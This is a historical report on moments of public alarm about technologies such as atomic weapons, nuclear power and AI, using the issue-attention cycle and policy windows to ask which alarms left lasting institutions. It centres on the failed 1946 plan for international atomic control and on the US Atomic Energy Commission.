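# Historical moments of technological alarm and the institutions they left behind

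## What counts as an alarm and what counts as an institution left behind

Since 1945, a handful of technologies have gone within months from a specialists' worry to front-page news. The atomic bomb did so in 1945, gene splicing in 1974, civilian nuclear power in 1979, the nuclear arms race in the early 1980s, the burning of fossil fuels in 1988 and artificial intelligence in 2023. Each time, scientists, campaigners or officials asked for a treaty, an inspectorate, a pause in research or a panel of experts to contain the danger. Some of these requests led to organisations that still have offices and budgets, while others led to many publications but little else. Explaining why requires first deciding what counts as an "alarm" and an "institution", because both words can be read broadly or narrowly.

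An alarm is a short period in which a technology's dangers suddenly draw wide public and official attention. A warning that stays inside a laboratory or a journal does not qualify, and neither does mild unease that lasts for decades.

In this report, an institution is an organisation, or a set of binding or routinely followed rules, that has its own staff, money, legal basis or procedure. The political scientist Samuel Huntington, whom Janda quotes in *Political Parties*, defined institutions more broadly as "stable, valued, recurring patterns of behavior", which would include customs and taboos. Customs matter, but they have no founding date or funding record to look up. The narrower definition also excludes open letters, one-off conferences and commissions of inquiry that report and disband. A moratorium, meaning an agreed temporary halt to an activity, counts only if it becomes a set of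 rules backed by a procedure.

Concern and organisation need separate measures. If the founding of an agency counted as the proof of alarm, every alarm on record would have left an agency behind, and the alarms that produced none would be missed. Nor is a well-staffed agency proof that the public is still worried, because its budget may be renewed out of habit. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) measured the two separately for the US federal government. It gauged concern from Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, and organisation from the government's own record of bodies founded, replaced and abolished.

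Both measures have flaws. War and the economy crowd most technological dangers out of the Gallup answers, and organisations can change their work without changing their structure, as the Army Corps of Engineers did when it took up environmental aims. News coverage is another measure of concern. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found language about risk, harm and related subjects in 37.7% of AI articles before the chatbot's release and 44.8% after. This modest rise in share doesn't reflect any growth in the number of articles, so it is a poor guide to how much the average reader saw about danger.

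### How attention rises and fades

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the American economist Anthony Downs gave the best-known account of what happens to public concern. He argued that most "crises" in American domestic life reflect a cycle of rising interest and then boredom, rather than changes in real conditions. He called this the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages.

1. The pre-problem stage. A bad condition exists and some experts may already be alarmed, but the public has not noticed. Conditions are usually worse now than they will be when it does.
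2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. Some dramatic series of events, such as the US urban riots of 1965 to 1967, makes people aware of the problem. Along with the alarm comes confidence that society can solve it fairly soon, which politicians are under pressure to encourage.
3. Realising the cost of significant progress. People learn that a remedy would take a lot of money and also sacrifices by large groups, because the arrangements that do the harm benefit somebody. Cars cause smog and traffic jams, and they also let millions of people get about.
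4. Gradual decline of intense public interest. Some people lose heart, some push a threatening thought away, and some get bored. By this time another problem has usually begun its own alarmed discovery.
5. The post-problem stage. The issue settles into a long twilight of lesser attention, with occasional revivals.

An alarm, as defined above, belongs to Downs's stage of alarmed discovery. His cycle is useful for a history of institutions because its last stage covers what remains after interest fades. Governments may have created new bodies and programmes while interest was high, and these "almost always persist and often have some impact" after the public has turned to something else. On this view, the issue never quite returns to where it started.

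Whether an alarm leaves a permanent institution may depend on when people realise the cost. Peters and Hogwood point out that Downs never made clear whether this happens before or after government has acted. If people realise the cost first, enthusiasm may collapse before anyone has founded anything. If government acts first, concern has already produced agencies and programmes, and those do not automatically disappear when the cost comes to light.

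Downs's cycle may also be a poor fit for technological dangers. He had in mind problems such as poverty and bad public transport, and he listed three traits that make an issue prone to the cycle: only a minority suffers from it, the arrangements behind it benefit a majority or a powerful few, and it does not stay exciting. The second trait easily extends to electricity, oil and software, but the first does not fit dangers such as nuclear war or a much hotter climate, which threaten nearly everybody while hurting few people on the day of the alarm. Peters and Hogwood add that attention set off by outside events, such as wars and energy crises, need not follow Downs's path, because the event has a course of its own. So the cycle is better treated as a default expectation about public interest than as a law. Downs's claim about persistence is tested later, against the survival rates of public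 bodies.

### The policy window

Downs explains why the time for action is short, but not why one short period produces a new body and another does not. The political scientist John Kingdon proposed an answer in 1984. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) describes his account as three separate processes: attention to problems, which shifts abruptly; work on solutions, which is slow; and politics, meaning the national mood, elections and officeholders' willingness to act. A policy window is the brief time when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political willingness coincide. Suppose an island depends on a single ferry line. A harbour engineer has spent six years drafting a plan for a ferry safety board and revising it with captains, but no minister has read it. One winter a ferry sinks, just after a new government that wants to prove itself has taken office.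 The engineer gets the plan to the transport minister that week, and by spring the island has a board. Without the draft, the island would have spent the spring arguing about what to do, and by summer public attention would have moved on. In Kingdon's view, most windows close before anything is done.

Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people like the engineer, who put time and effort into a proposal and then tie it to a problem when the chance comes. The years of trimming matter as much as the week of the sinking. Kingdon called this process "softening", through which a proposal becomes technically workable, affordable and tolerable to the people who would have to live with it. He also noticed that attention to a problem may rise and stay high only when policymakers know that a solution exists, so a ready plan may prolong an alarm as well as benefit from it.

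The idea of a policy window is too flexible, because it can explain any outcome. Researchers can infer that a window opened whenever a new body appeared and that it closed whenever none did. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis acknowledge a long-running complaint that researchers use Kingdon's vocabulary without agreeing on what the words mean. Looking for evidence of each ingredient apart from the outcome partly solves the problem. For the proposal, this means finding the text and dating it, to see whether somebody had a worked-out plan before the triggering event or people started drafting afterwards. Political willingness is harder to establish independently, and a historian who knows the outcome will always be tempted to infer willingness from it.

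### What can become of a new body

Peters and Hogwood distinguish three fates for an organisation founded in a surge of concern. Maintenance means it carries on with the same task, because nobody challenges it or because the people in charge see no better alternative. Succession means one or more new organisations replace it and work on similar problems or serve similar people. Termination means government abolishes it without replacing it.

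A casual count mistakes succession for closure, because the old institution's name disappears from the register even though another body may continue its work. Peters and Hogwood also observe that replacing an institution involves different politics from founding one. Nobody has to prove any longer that the problem is government's business, and there are now employees and beneficiaries with something concrete to lose.

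Downs cited the Office of Economic Opportunity, set up in 1964 to run President Johnson's War on Poverty, as an example of a lasting body, and noted in 1972 that it still existed. It later met two of these fates. LaRochelle (2023), in *A Mission Without Precedent*, describes how President Nixon tried and failed to abolish the office in 1973, how it became the Community Services Administration in 1974, and how the Reagan administration shut that down on 30 September 1981. LaRochelle attributes the different outcomes largely to management. Nixon's attempt was haphazard and openly political, while Reagan gave the job to an experienced administrator. Public bodies may therefore persist partly because closing one takes skill, in which case their survival is weak evidence that anybody still wants them.

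### Three questions for every case

A body is durable if it still operates, under the same or a successor name, at least ten years after the alarm. The poverty office and its successor lasted seventeen years, so they were durable without being permanent. Organisations that date from the alarm of 2023 cannot pass this test before 2033, and the most anyone can say of them is that they are surviving. Durability is only a beginning, though. Every case calls for three separate answers:

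1. Does the body still exist?
2. Does it do its job?
3. Did it reduce the danger?

An institution can exist without doing its job. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, sorts international economic organisations into the living, the dead and the "zombies", which keep their offices open and hold meetings but make little progress towards their stated goals. To count as alive, an organisation must meet at least once a year and make some progress on its mandate. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African economic body, met in full in 2012 for the first time in eighteen years, yet at least one scholarly dataset records it only as existing. Stagnant organisations also tend to rename themselves, so a successor's name proves only continuity. But in a later policy brief, *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, Gray (2026) argues that a stagnant body that keeps meeting can preserve legal authority,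 institutional memory and working contacts, and can use them when politics changes.

Reducing the danger is an even harder standard, because testing it requires a comparison with a world in which the body never existed. In *Intergovernmental Institutions*, Mitchell, Underdal and colleagues review decades of research on environmental agreements and distinguish compliance from effectiveness. Governments tend to agree to what they already planned to do, so they can comply fully with a treaty that has no influence on them. To show influence, a researcher has to estimate what states would have done without the agreement and trace how the agreement caused the difference.

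The island's ferry board shows that an institution can last and do its job without reducing the danger. Twenty years after the sinking, it has a building, sixty staff and a legal duty to inspect every lifeboat once a year, which it fulfils. But ferries on that route sink because their owners overload them, and the board has no power over loading. Passengers drown at the same rate as on a neighbouring island that never set up a board. If drownings had halved because a bridge opened and most travellers stopped taking the ferry, the board would look effective but would still have made no difference.

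We can count deaths from ferry accidents, but several of the alarms since 1945 concerned catastrophes that have never happened. The absence of a catastrophe proves little about an institution, because luck or deterrence could also explain it. In these cases we have only indirect evidence, such as how many weapons exist, how much carbon dioxide is emitted, and how often reactors come close to an accident. For some institutions, nobody knows whether they worked.

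### The six episodes

The dates below mark when attention to each alarm peaked. In most cases, specialists had already been worried for years. The 1980–84 entry covers both a mass movement and a scientific warning that came during it.

| Alarm | Trigger | Who raised it | What they demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–46, atomic weapons | The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Scientists from the US bomb project | International control of atomic energy; civilian control at home |
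| 1974–75, recombinant DNA | New methods for joining DNA from different species | Molecular biologists doing the work | A voluntary halt to some experiments until safety rules existed |
| 1979, nuclear power | Partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania | Residents, reporters, anti-nuclear groups, a presidential commission | Safer operation and stricter oversight; from some, an end to nuclear power |
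| 1980–84, nuclear war | Stalled arms control and new missiles; in 1983, calculations that smoke from burning cities could chill the planet | Peace groups, churches and town meetings; then atmospheric scientists | A mutual US–Soviet halt to testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons; deep cuts in arsenals |
| 1988, climate change | A hot, dry American summer and testimony to the US Senate that warming had begun | Climate scientists, joined by some officials and environmental groups | Cuts in carbon dioxide emissions and an international convention |
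| 2023, artificial intelligence | The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and of the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023 | AI researchers and some heads of AI companies | A six-month pause in training more powerful models; priority for the risk of human extinction |

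## International ownership of atomic energy: the 1946 proposal and why it failed

Less than a year after Hiroshima, the US government offered to give up the atomic bomb and hand the industry behind it to an international owner. The offer grew out of a declaration of 15 November 1945, in which the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada said that there was no adequate military defence against atomic weapons and that no single nation could keep a monopoly of them. The Soviet Union agreed in December to a United Nations body on atomic energy, and in January 1946 the General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of confining atomic energy to peaceful uses, removing atomic weapons from national arsenals and protecting states that kept the rules against violations by others.

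The United States needed a position on the international control of atomic energy, so Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which passed the work to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, supplied the expertise in nuclear physics. The other three were executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. The consultants toured the bomb plants and worked on little else for seven weeks. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians usually call the Acheson–Lilienthal report, set out their conclusions.

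### Why inspection alone would fail

The consultants first considered having nations promise not to make bombs and inspectors check that they kept the promise, but soon gave up the idea because peaceful and military work share all but the last steps. A reactor that heats a city also produces plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. An inspector at the reactor would find nothing illegal and would have to work out what the owner meant to do with the plutonium.

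Inspection would also have been hard to staff. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, a factory that separates the explosive form of uranium from the ordinary kind. Those inspectors would have to check meters and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. Few able people would want such a job. An inspector who only audited would also fall behind the science, and could hardly look for a factory built on a principle he didn't know about.

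There was also a political problem, since every inspection would question a government's honesty in front of its own citizens. Suspicion would give governments a reason to cheat, because a country that feared its neighbour was secretly building bombs would want to start first. The consultants still called inspection vital, and looked for other measures that would reduce the job to one that inspectors could do.

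### Owning the dangerous steps

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed transferring all dangerous atomic work from national governments to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It defined an activity as dangerous if it helped solve any of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into explosive material, and building the weapon.

Suppose surveyors find a uranium mine in a remote valley. If countries have only promised not to make bombs, the mine's owner can say that the ore is for a power station, and inspectors have to follow each tonne for years to find out whether that is true. If only the Authority may mine uranium, the mine itself is a violation. Barnard and colleagues compared it to a "red light", because inspectors would need no evidence about the owner's motives.

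The scheme relied on a fact of physics. Uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and it occurs in rich concentrations only under special geological conditions. Thorium, a related metal, cannot start a chain reaction but can yield more explosive material once somebody has enough uranium, so the consultants included it as a precaution. Control would then follow the fuel from the ground to the power station:

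1. Mining. The Authority would survey the world for uranium and thorium, own or lease every useful deposit and do all the digging. Its geologists would need a right of entry everywhere, though the consultants hoped to use it less as surveys ruled regions out. An unauthorised mine would give the earliest warning.
2. Refining. The Authority would run the refineries that turn ore into metal or salt and would own the stockpiles. Anyone else's refinery or hoard would be illegal whatever its purpose.
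3. Making explosive material. One route is to separate uranium-235, the rare explosive form, from the rest of the metal. The other is to turn uranium into plutonium in a reactor and extract it chemically. The consultants thought this step the most dangerous of all. The Authority would own every such plant, including the American ones at Oak Ridge and Hanford.
4. Weapons research. Only the Authority could study atomic explosives, so that its staff would learn of any new route to a bomb before a government could exploit it.
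5. Peaceful use. Nations, firms and universities could work with radioactive tracers, small research reactors and eventually power reactors under licence. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, meaning fuel mixed with another form of the same element to spoil it as an explosive. Engineers who came to give advice would inspect the reactor on the same visit.

To make a bomb in secret, a government would have to hide illegal work at several of these steps at once, and Barnard and colleagues thought the effort would be too large to conceal. They suggested that if the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it should take its evidence to the International Court, which could then ask the government for access.

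A government might also seize the Authority's plants on its own soil, and no UN guard could stop a great power from doing so. The consultants therefore wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among nations, so that a seizure would alert the others without leaving them at a disadvantage. But this meant putting plants that could supply a bomb in countries that had never had one. Bernard Baruch, who later presented the American plan, estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, while one that had seized a plant would need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. International ownership would therefore give other countries a clear warning and some time to act on it.

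Denaturing was the weakest part of the plan. The consultants admitted that a skilled state could remove the added material, and guessed that it would need two or three years to turn the fuel of one power reactor into a few bombs. Public doubts came quickly. A press release of 9 April 1946 (State Department, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946) announced that General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, had called leading scientists together to judge how much safety the technique gave. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that denaturing never worked as the planners had hoped. Without it, the Authority would have had to guard ordinary power reactors nearly as closely as bomb plants. The consultants expected the Authority to own about half of any large atomic power industry even if denaturing worked, because each kilowatt from a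 safe reactor required roughly another from the dangerous plants that made its fuel.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, to present the plan. Baruch gave his speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. In the speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the Authority keeps most of its powers, but the plan's other terms are harsher.

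Baruch put more emphasis on punishment. Barnard and colleagues had concentrated on warning of violations and left other nations to respond "alone or in concert". Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for five offences: having or using a bomb illegally, having or separating bomb material illegally, seizing the Authority's property, wilfully interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without its licence.

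Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto any punishment, including its own. Baruch then declared that there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy. He said this applied only to atomic matters, but the Soviet Union could expect to lose most votes in the UN of 1946, and the veto was its main protection there.

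Baruch also specified when the United States would disarm. Acheson's committee had deliberately left this open, writing in its covering letter that the plan required the country to stop making bombs "at some stage" but not at any particular one. Under Baruch's version, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system had been agreed and was working, with punishments in place.

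Baruch also loosened the requirement for international ownership. He spoke of "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities and left for later how different ore deposits would be controlled. Zaidi and Dafoe interpret this as a shift of mining and refining towards private industry. Baruch inherited the idea of an early survey of Soviet raw materials, although they count it among his hawkish changes. Barnard and colleagues had already written that the Authority's first major task must be to find and control the world's raw materials.

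### Gromyko's reply

On 19 June, five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko presented a plan that began with disarmament, the last step in the American plan. *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946) would have required countries to promise never to make or use atomic weapons. They would also have had to destroy existing weapons, which only the United States had, within three months of the treaty taking effect.

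The rest of the proposal had much less substance. As Zaidi and Dafoe summarise it, each country would punish violators under its own laws. One UN committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would make sure countries kept the agreement, both under a Security Council in which the veto still applied. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, objected that bans alone had a poor record. *SOVIET’S PROPOSAL*, a July 1946 press report on Papers Past, describes him recalling that thirty countries had signed a protocol against gas and germ warfare in 1925, but all the major states had continued their research and built up great stocks.

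The Soviets also had reasonable objections to the order of steps in the American plan. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the United States should go on making bombs through most of the transition. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, similarly argued that Moscow's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the plan asked it to give up both before Washington decided whether to continue.

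| Order | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First | Washington explains enough theory for governments to judge the plan. The US may shorten a capable rival's five-year bomb programme by up to a year; the USSR risks almost nothing. | Countries renounce atomic weapons and destroy their bombs within three months. The US loses its counterweight to the Soviet army; the USSR has no bombs to lose. |
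| Second | The Authority starts work, surveying and taking over uranium and thorium. The US shares most of its remaining science; the USSR reveals its deposits, and perhaps secret sites, to a country that still has bombs. | UN committees exchange information and oversee compliance. The US shares its science without knowing what Soviet laboratories are doing; the USSR risks some exposure, which its veto can limit. |
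| Third | The Authority runs plants in several countries. The US loses its lead in know-how, and a host could seize a plant; the USSR accepts foreign managers on its soil. | Governments punish violators under their own laws. Neither side has a remedy short of war if the other cheats. |
| Last | With controls and penalties working, the US stops making bombs and disposes of its stock. The US now depends on the Authority; the USSR has depended on American good faith until this point. | No further stage. |

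Compromise would have been difficult because the two sides had such different things to give up. The United States could destroy its bombs and still know how to build more, but the Soviet Union could never make its mines and laboratories secret again once American planners knew where they were. In that respect, early disarmament would have been a smaller sacrifice for Washington than it seemed, especially since the United States had only about seven bombs at the end of 1946. Hardly anybody knew that number, though, so the arsenal's reputation was still very useful in diplomacy.

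### From the vote to the dissolution

The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes a cable of 27 October 1946 in which the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, linked atomic control to a separate General Assembly debate on reducing all armaments. On 7 November he suggested to Stalin that the Soviet proposal should also include a body for international control, created through the Security Council.

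Baruch wanted a decision before the end of the year. On 5 December he proposed text for the Commission's report, and Gromyko forwarded it to Moscow (*Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, 1946). The Commission voted on 30 December, according to a declassified US chronology in the online archive of ICAAD, a human rights group. Ten members approved the main principles of the American plan and none opposed them, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Commission sent its report to the Security Council the next day. The ten votes meant little because Washington was worried about the Soviet Union, and the plan could not control atomic energy there without Soviet agreement. The plan was a dead letter by early 1947, according to OSTI's *international control* on the US Energy Department's history site.

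The meetings went on for almost three more years. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, the Security Council failed to settle the matter and sent it back to the Commission in March 1947. The Soviet Union made new proposals in June, and the Commission wrote a second report in September. In its third report, in May 1948, the Commission admitted that it had reached a stalemate. The General Assembly asked it to keep trying.

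Neither side had moved far from its position of June 1946. When national quotas for atomic production came up in 1948, Soviet delegates received a draft directive to treat them as useless without a ban on atomic weapons. After more than three years of talks, a speaker from the other side complained in the UN General Assembly that Moscow was still offering a ban with no effective means of enforcement.

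The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the talks stopped in November. By then the United States had more than a hundred bombs. In November 1951 the United States, Britain and France proposed gradually disclosing and verifying all armaments, including atomic ones. They kept the majority's plan of the 1940s as the basis for atomic control. According to the chronology held by ICAAD, Moscow rejected this and again asked for a ban. In January 1952 the General Assembly dissolved the Atomic Energy Commission and set up a Disarmament Commission as its successor. The proposed Atomic Development Authority never received a charter.

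### Who or what was to blame

Stalin's own bomb programme is the hardest obstacle to dismiss. Historians reviewed by Zaidi and Dafoe believe he was fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and was unlikely to accept international control in any form. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either.

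The Soviet cables mostly support this. *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, from the University of Maryland Digital Archive, notes in its introduction to the cables that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks carefully without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable. Molotov's suggestion of a control body is the best evidence of flexibility, but he wanted to create it through the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. This evidence calls for some caution because historians have written far less about Soviet than American atomic diplomacy, and Gromyko was recalling a policy he had spent years defending.

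American insincerity is harder to assess, because people lost faith in the plan at different times, and some never had much. The consultants seem to have believed in it. Truman was interested enough in early 1946 to let it go forward. Yet Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of that year, around the time of Baruch's speech, his administration had given up whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda. More generally, they find that radical proposals for control can win broad support when a technology looks dangerous enough, but that the support may be "tenuous and cynical". Some officials backed the plan because it was popular. Byrnes wanted, among other things, to keep atomic policy in the State Department and away from Congress. Baruch's team thought the plan was the most that America could safely offer and preferred no agreement to a weaker one. By mid-1947 even Oppenheimer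 was urging the American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

The polls that Zaidi and Dafoe collect show a public with similarly mixed feelings. In September 1945, about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb with other countries, although 90% thought the United States could not keep it for long. A month later, 67% liked the idea of an agreement among the major powers never to use atomic bombs in war, but only 17% supported control through the Security Council. Most people wanted the result without a powerful international body to bring it about. News of Soviet atomic spies in February 1946 then made sharing anything look reckless. Truman picked Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him, and soon regretted it. Baruch rewrote the plan partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's plan.

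Stalin would probably have rejected the March report even if Baruch had presented it unaltered. The Soviet Union would still have had to admit foreign surveyors, hand over its mines and accept foreign-run plants, while the United States kept its bombs until an unspecified date. Stalin was already opposed to foreign inspectors. The fight over the veto probably still did harm, because it used up months on a point of little practical value. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the UN would break down and the others would act as they saw fit, with or without a veto. By then Baruch had made so much of the issue in public that he had little room to retreat.

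Secrecy did its damage mainly in Washington. Groves usually told people that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He based this partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's good uranium ore, and few outsiders knew enough to contradict him. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, made a much more accurate estimate in September 1944. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they expected the American and British lead to last three or four years at most. Officials who believed Groves had little reason to make major concessions for an agreement. Secrecy also misled the armed forces, and a war plan of January 1946 called for 196 bombs, nearly thirty times the number that existed at the end of that year. Even so, Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better-informed policymaking would have produced a deal, and given Stalin's position that seems right.

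No change of personnel would have solved the problem of verifying that each side was keeping its word. Washington would not disarm without enough access to the Soviet Union to rule out a hidden bomb programme. For Moscow, that much access would have given American bombers a list of targets, at a time when some American generals favoured a preventive war. The consultants' proposal for international ownership was a clever way to make cheating recognisable, but it made this problem worse because it required more foreigners on Soviet soil, with more authority, than inspection did. Mutual trust might have made the intrusion bearable, but by 1946 the two governments were already quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran.

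Zaidi and Dafoe think an agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as rough military equality between the two powers, or Stalin dying in the autumn of 1945 and a more accommodating leader succeeding him. Timing may also have mattered, since in Kingdon's terms the proposal was not ready when the policy window opened. The first detailed plan appeared seven months after Hiroshima, when the spy scandal had already broken and Stalin's programme was under way. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and open talks on control before anyone used it. Roosevelt came away wondering whether Bohr was a security risk, and Churchill thought him close to "mortal crimes". Soviet agents had been spying on the project since 1943, so an early approach might have told Stalin little new, but it would have reached him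 before Hiroshima.

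## What did follow from the atomic scientists' campaign

The negotiations over international ownership of atomic energy failed, but the scientists who had campaigned for it founded a lobby and a journal that both still operate. They also changed the law that decided who would run atomic energy in the United States. An international inspectorate opened eleven years later, though largely for reasons other than their campaign.

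### The scientists organise

The campaign began before the public knew about the bomb. In June 1945, seven scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory wrote a secret memorandum to the War Department's advisers on atomic policy. The memorandum, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), argued against using the bomb on Japan without warning and proposed that the United States first demonstrate it in a desert or on a barren island, in front of observers from all the Allied nations. The scientists were thinking mainly about the years after the war, when a country that had built such a weapon in secret and used it without notice would struggle to persuade others that it wanted the weapon abolished.

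Franck and his colleagues expected an arms race to begin no later than the morning after the bomb first appeared. They thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union took four. They doubted that secrecy or control of the world's uranium could protect the United States for long, because Soviet physicists already understood the basic science and such a large country probably had its own ore. As one remedy, they suggested rationing uranium, a simpler idea than the 1946 plan to own the mines.

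The government held no demonstration, and a military censor inked out parts of the memorandum. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, treats the memorandum as part of the prehistory of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted it, helped found the *Bulletin* in Chicago in December 1945. The journal is best known for its Doomsday Clock, which since 1947 has shown how close to catastrophe its keepers think the world is.

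Scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and other laboratories formed associations that autumn, which joined to form the Federation of Atomic Scientists, later the Federation of American Scientists. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the federation had a small office in Washington and one secretary.

### The fight over the May–Johnson bill

The scientists first targeted the War Department's May–Johnson bill, which the department's advisers had started drafting before Hiroshima. The bill would have created an atomic energy commission with a powerful full-time administrator and deputy. Army officers could have held both posts in some circumstances. The commission would have owned all the materials, plants, patents and technical information needed to make atomic explosives. A scientist who shared atomic information could have faced a fine of up to $100,000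 or five years in prison.

On 3 October 1945 Truman urged Congress to pass the bill. Representative Andrew May allowed one day of public hearings, on 9 October, and Groves was among those who testified for it. The scientists were as angry about the haste as about the bill's contents. Leo Szilard, one of the Chicago seven, went to Washington with several colleagues to lobby Congress, and the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large federation of trade unions took their side. May gave way and held a second day of hearings on 18 October, at which Szilard testified.

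Scientists didn't all agree about the bill. Oppenheimer and two other leading physicists, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, thought it acceptable, according to Atomic Archive, and much of the opposition came from less famous people at Chicago and Oak Ridge. But Truman withdrew his support as the bill lost ground. Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut obtained a special committee on atomic energy, took the physicist Edward Condon as its adviser, and introduced a substitute bill on 20 December.

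In Kingdon's terms, the War Department had a proposal ready when the policy window opened and tried to get it passed before anybody could object. The scientists had no bill of their own in early October, but they won a delay that McMahon used to produce one. Their demand was also much easier to meet than international control, since it required the consent of Congress and the president but not of Stalin.

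### What the Atomic Energy Act created

Truman signed an amended version of McMahon's bill on 1 August 1946. On 1 January 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, made up of five civilians, took over the bomb project from the army. Its first chairman was Lilienthal, who had led the consultants on international ownership.

Civilian control was real, at least at first. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a note on the website The President and the Bomb, explains that the Atomic Energy Commission managed both military and peaceful work and held almost the entire nuclear stockpile under Truman. A Military Liaison Committee represented the armed forces. From Eisenhower's presidency onward, the military took custody of nearly every weapon.

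The Act also kept atomic energy under government control. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes a "virtual Government monopoly", under which private firms could not use the technology commercially. The scientists lost most on secrecy. McMahon's first draft had stressed research and openness, but late changes added severe punishments for spreading nuclear secrets, and the final law created a new legal category, Restricted Data, for information about atomic weapons and materials. The National WWII Museum credits the scientists with loosening restrictions on sharing knowledge. That may be true compared with May–Johnson, but it is a generous description, because the law carried much of the wartime secrecy into peacetime.

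The commission did the job Congress gave it, which was mainly to make weapons. It inherited parts for a handful of bombs, none of them fully assembled, and the stockpile grew more than tenfold within three years. The historian Alice Buck, who wrote an official account of the commission, credits its early focus on the "military atom" with producing sophisticated weapons and a fleet of nuclear submarines and surface ships. Civilian managers built this arsenal, although the scientists had hoped that civilians would treat atomic energy as more than a weapon.

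The atomic scientists' campaign mostly affected who sat on the Atomic Energy Commission and how much power the army had, because the War Department's bill would also have created a commission. It is hard to find evidence that these changes made the American nuclear arsenal smaller.

### Promoting and regulating the same industry

By 1954 American officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would overtake them in civilian reactors, and Congress rewrote the law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the industry to private firms and left the commission with three duties: to continue making weapons, to promote commercial nuclear power, and to protect the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock conclude that these duties "proved to be incompatible" within one agency.

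The commissioners wanted safe reactors, since one bad accident could ruin the industry, but they also worried that strict rules would scare off investors. In 1955 one of them, Willard Libby, warned that the benefits of atomic energy might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The licensing procedure was a compromise. A company could start building once it had given "reasonable assurance" that its reactor would be safe, and the commission would settle the remaining questions before allowing the reactor to operate. By then the company would have an expensive plant standing idle, which would give the commission a strong reason to approve it.

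In January 1956 a group of power companies under Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor designed to produce more fuel than it uses, on the shore of Lake Erie. The commission's panel of outside safety experts had reservations, but the commission issued a construction permit anyway. This angered the congressional committee that oversaw it. But members of that committee also wanted reactors built faster, and two of them introduced a bill that year to make the commission build six pilot reactors. The bill narrowly failed.

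The arrangement lasted until President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The Act abolished the commission and divided its work between two agencies (US Department of Energy, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing and safety of civilian reactors. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and weapons, and in 1977 became part of the new Department of Energy. Because successor agencies continued its work, the commission of 1946 counts as durable. The split also removed an obvious conflict of interest, since the commission had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, though the new regulator faced its own crisis at Three Mile Island in 1979.

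### Atoms for Peace and the international inspectors

Eisenhower returned to the international approach in December 1953, when he proposed an international atomic energy agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations. Walker and Wellock write that the Soviet Union's first test of a hydrogen device that summer had prompted the speech. Under his proposal, governments would contribute some of their uranium to the agency, which would make it available for peaceful uses.

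Eisenhower wanted to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, but Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial*, finds that he also wanted to make nuclear technology respectable despite its risks, turn public attention from bombs to power stations, and shape the new world order. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957.

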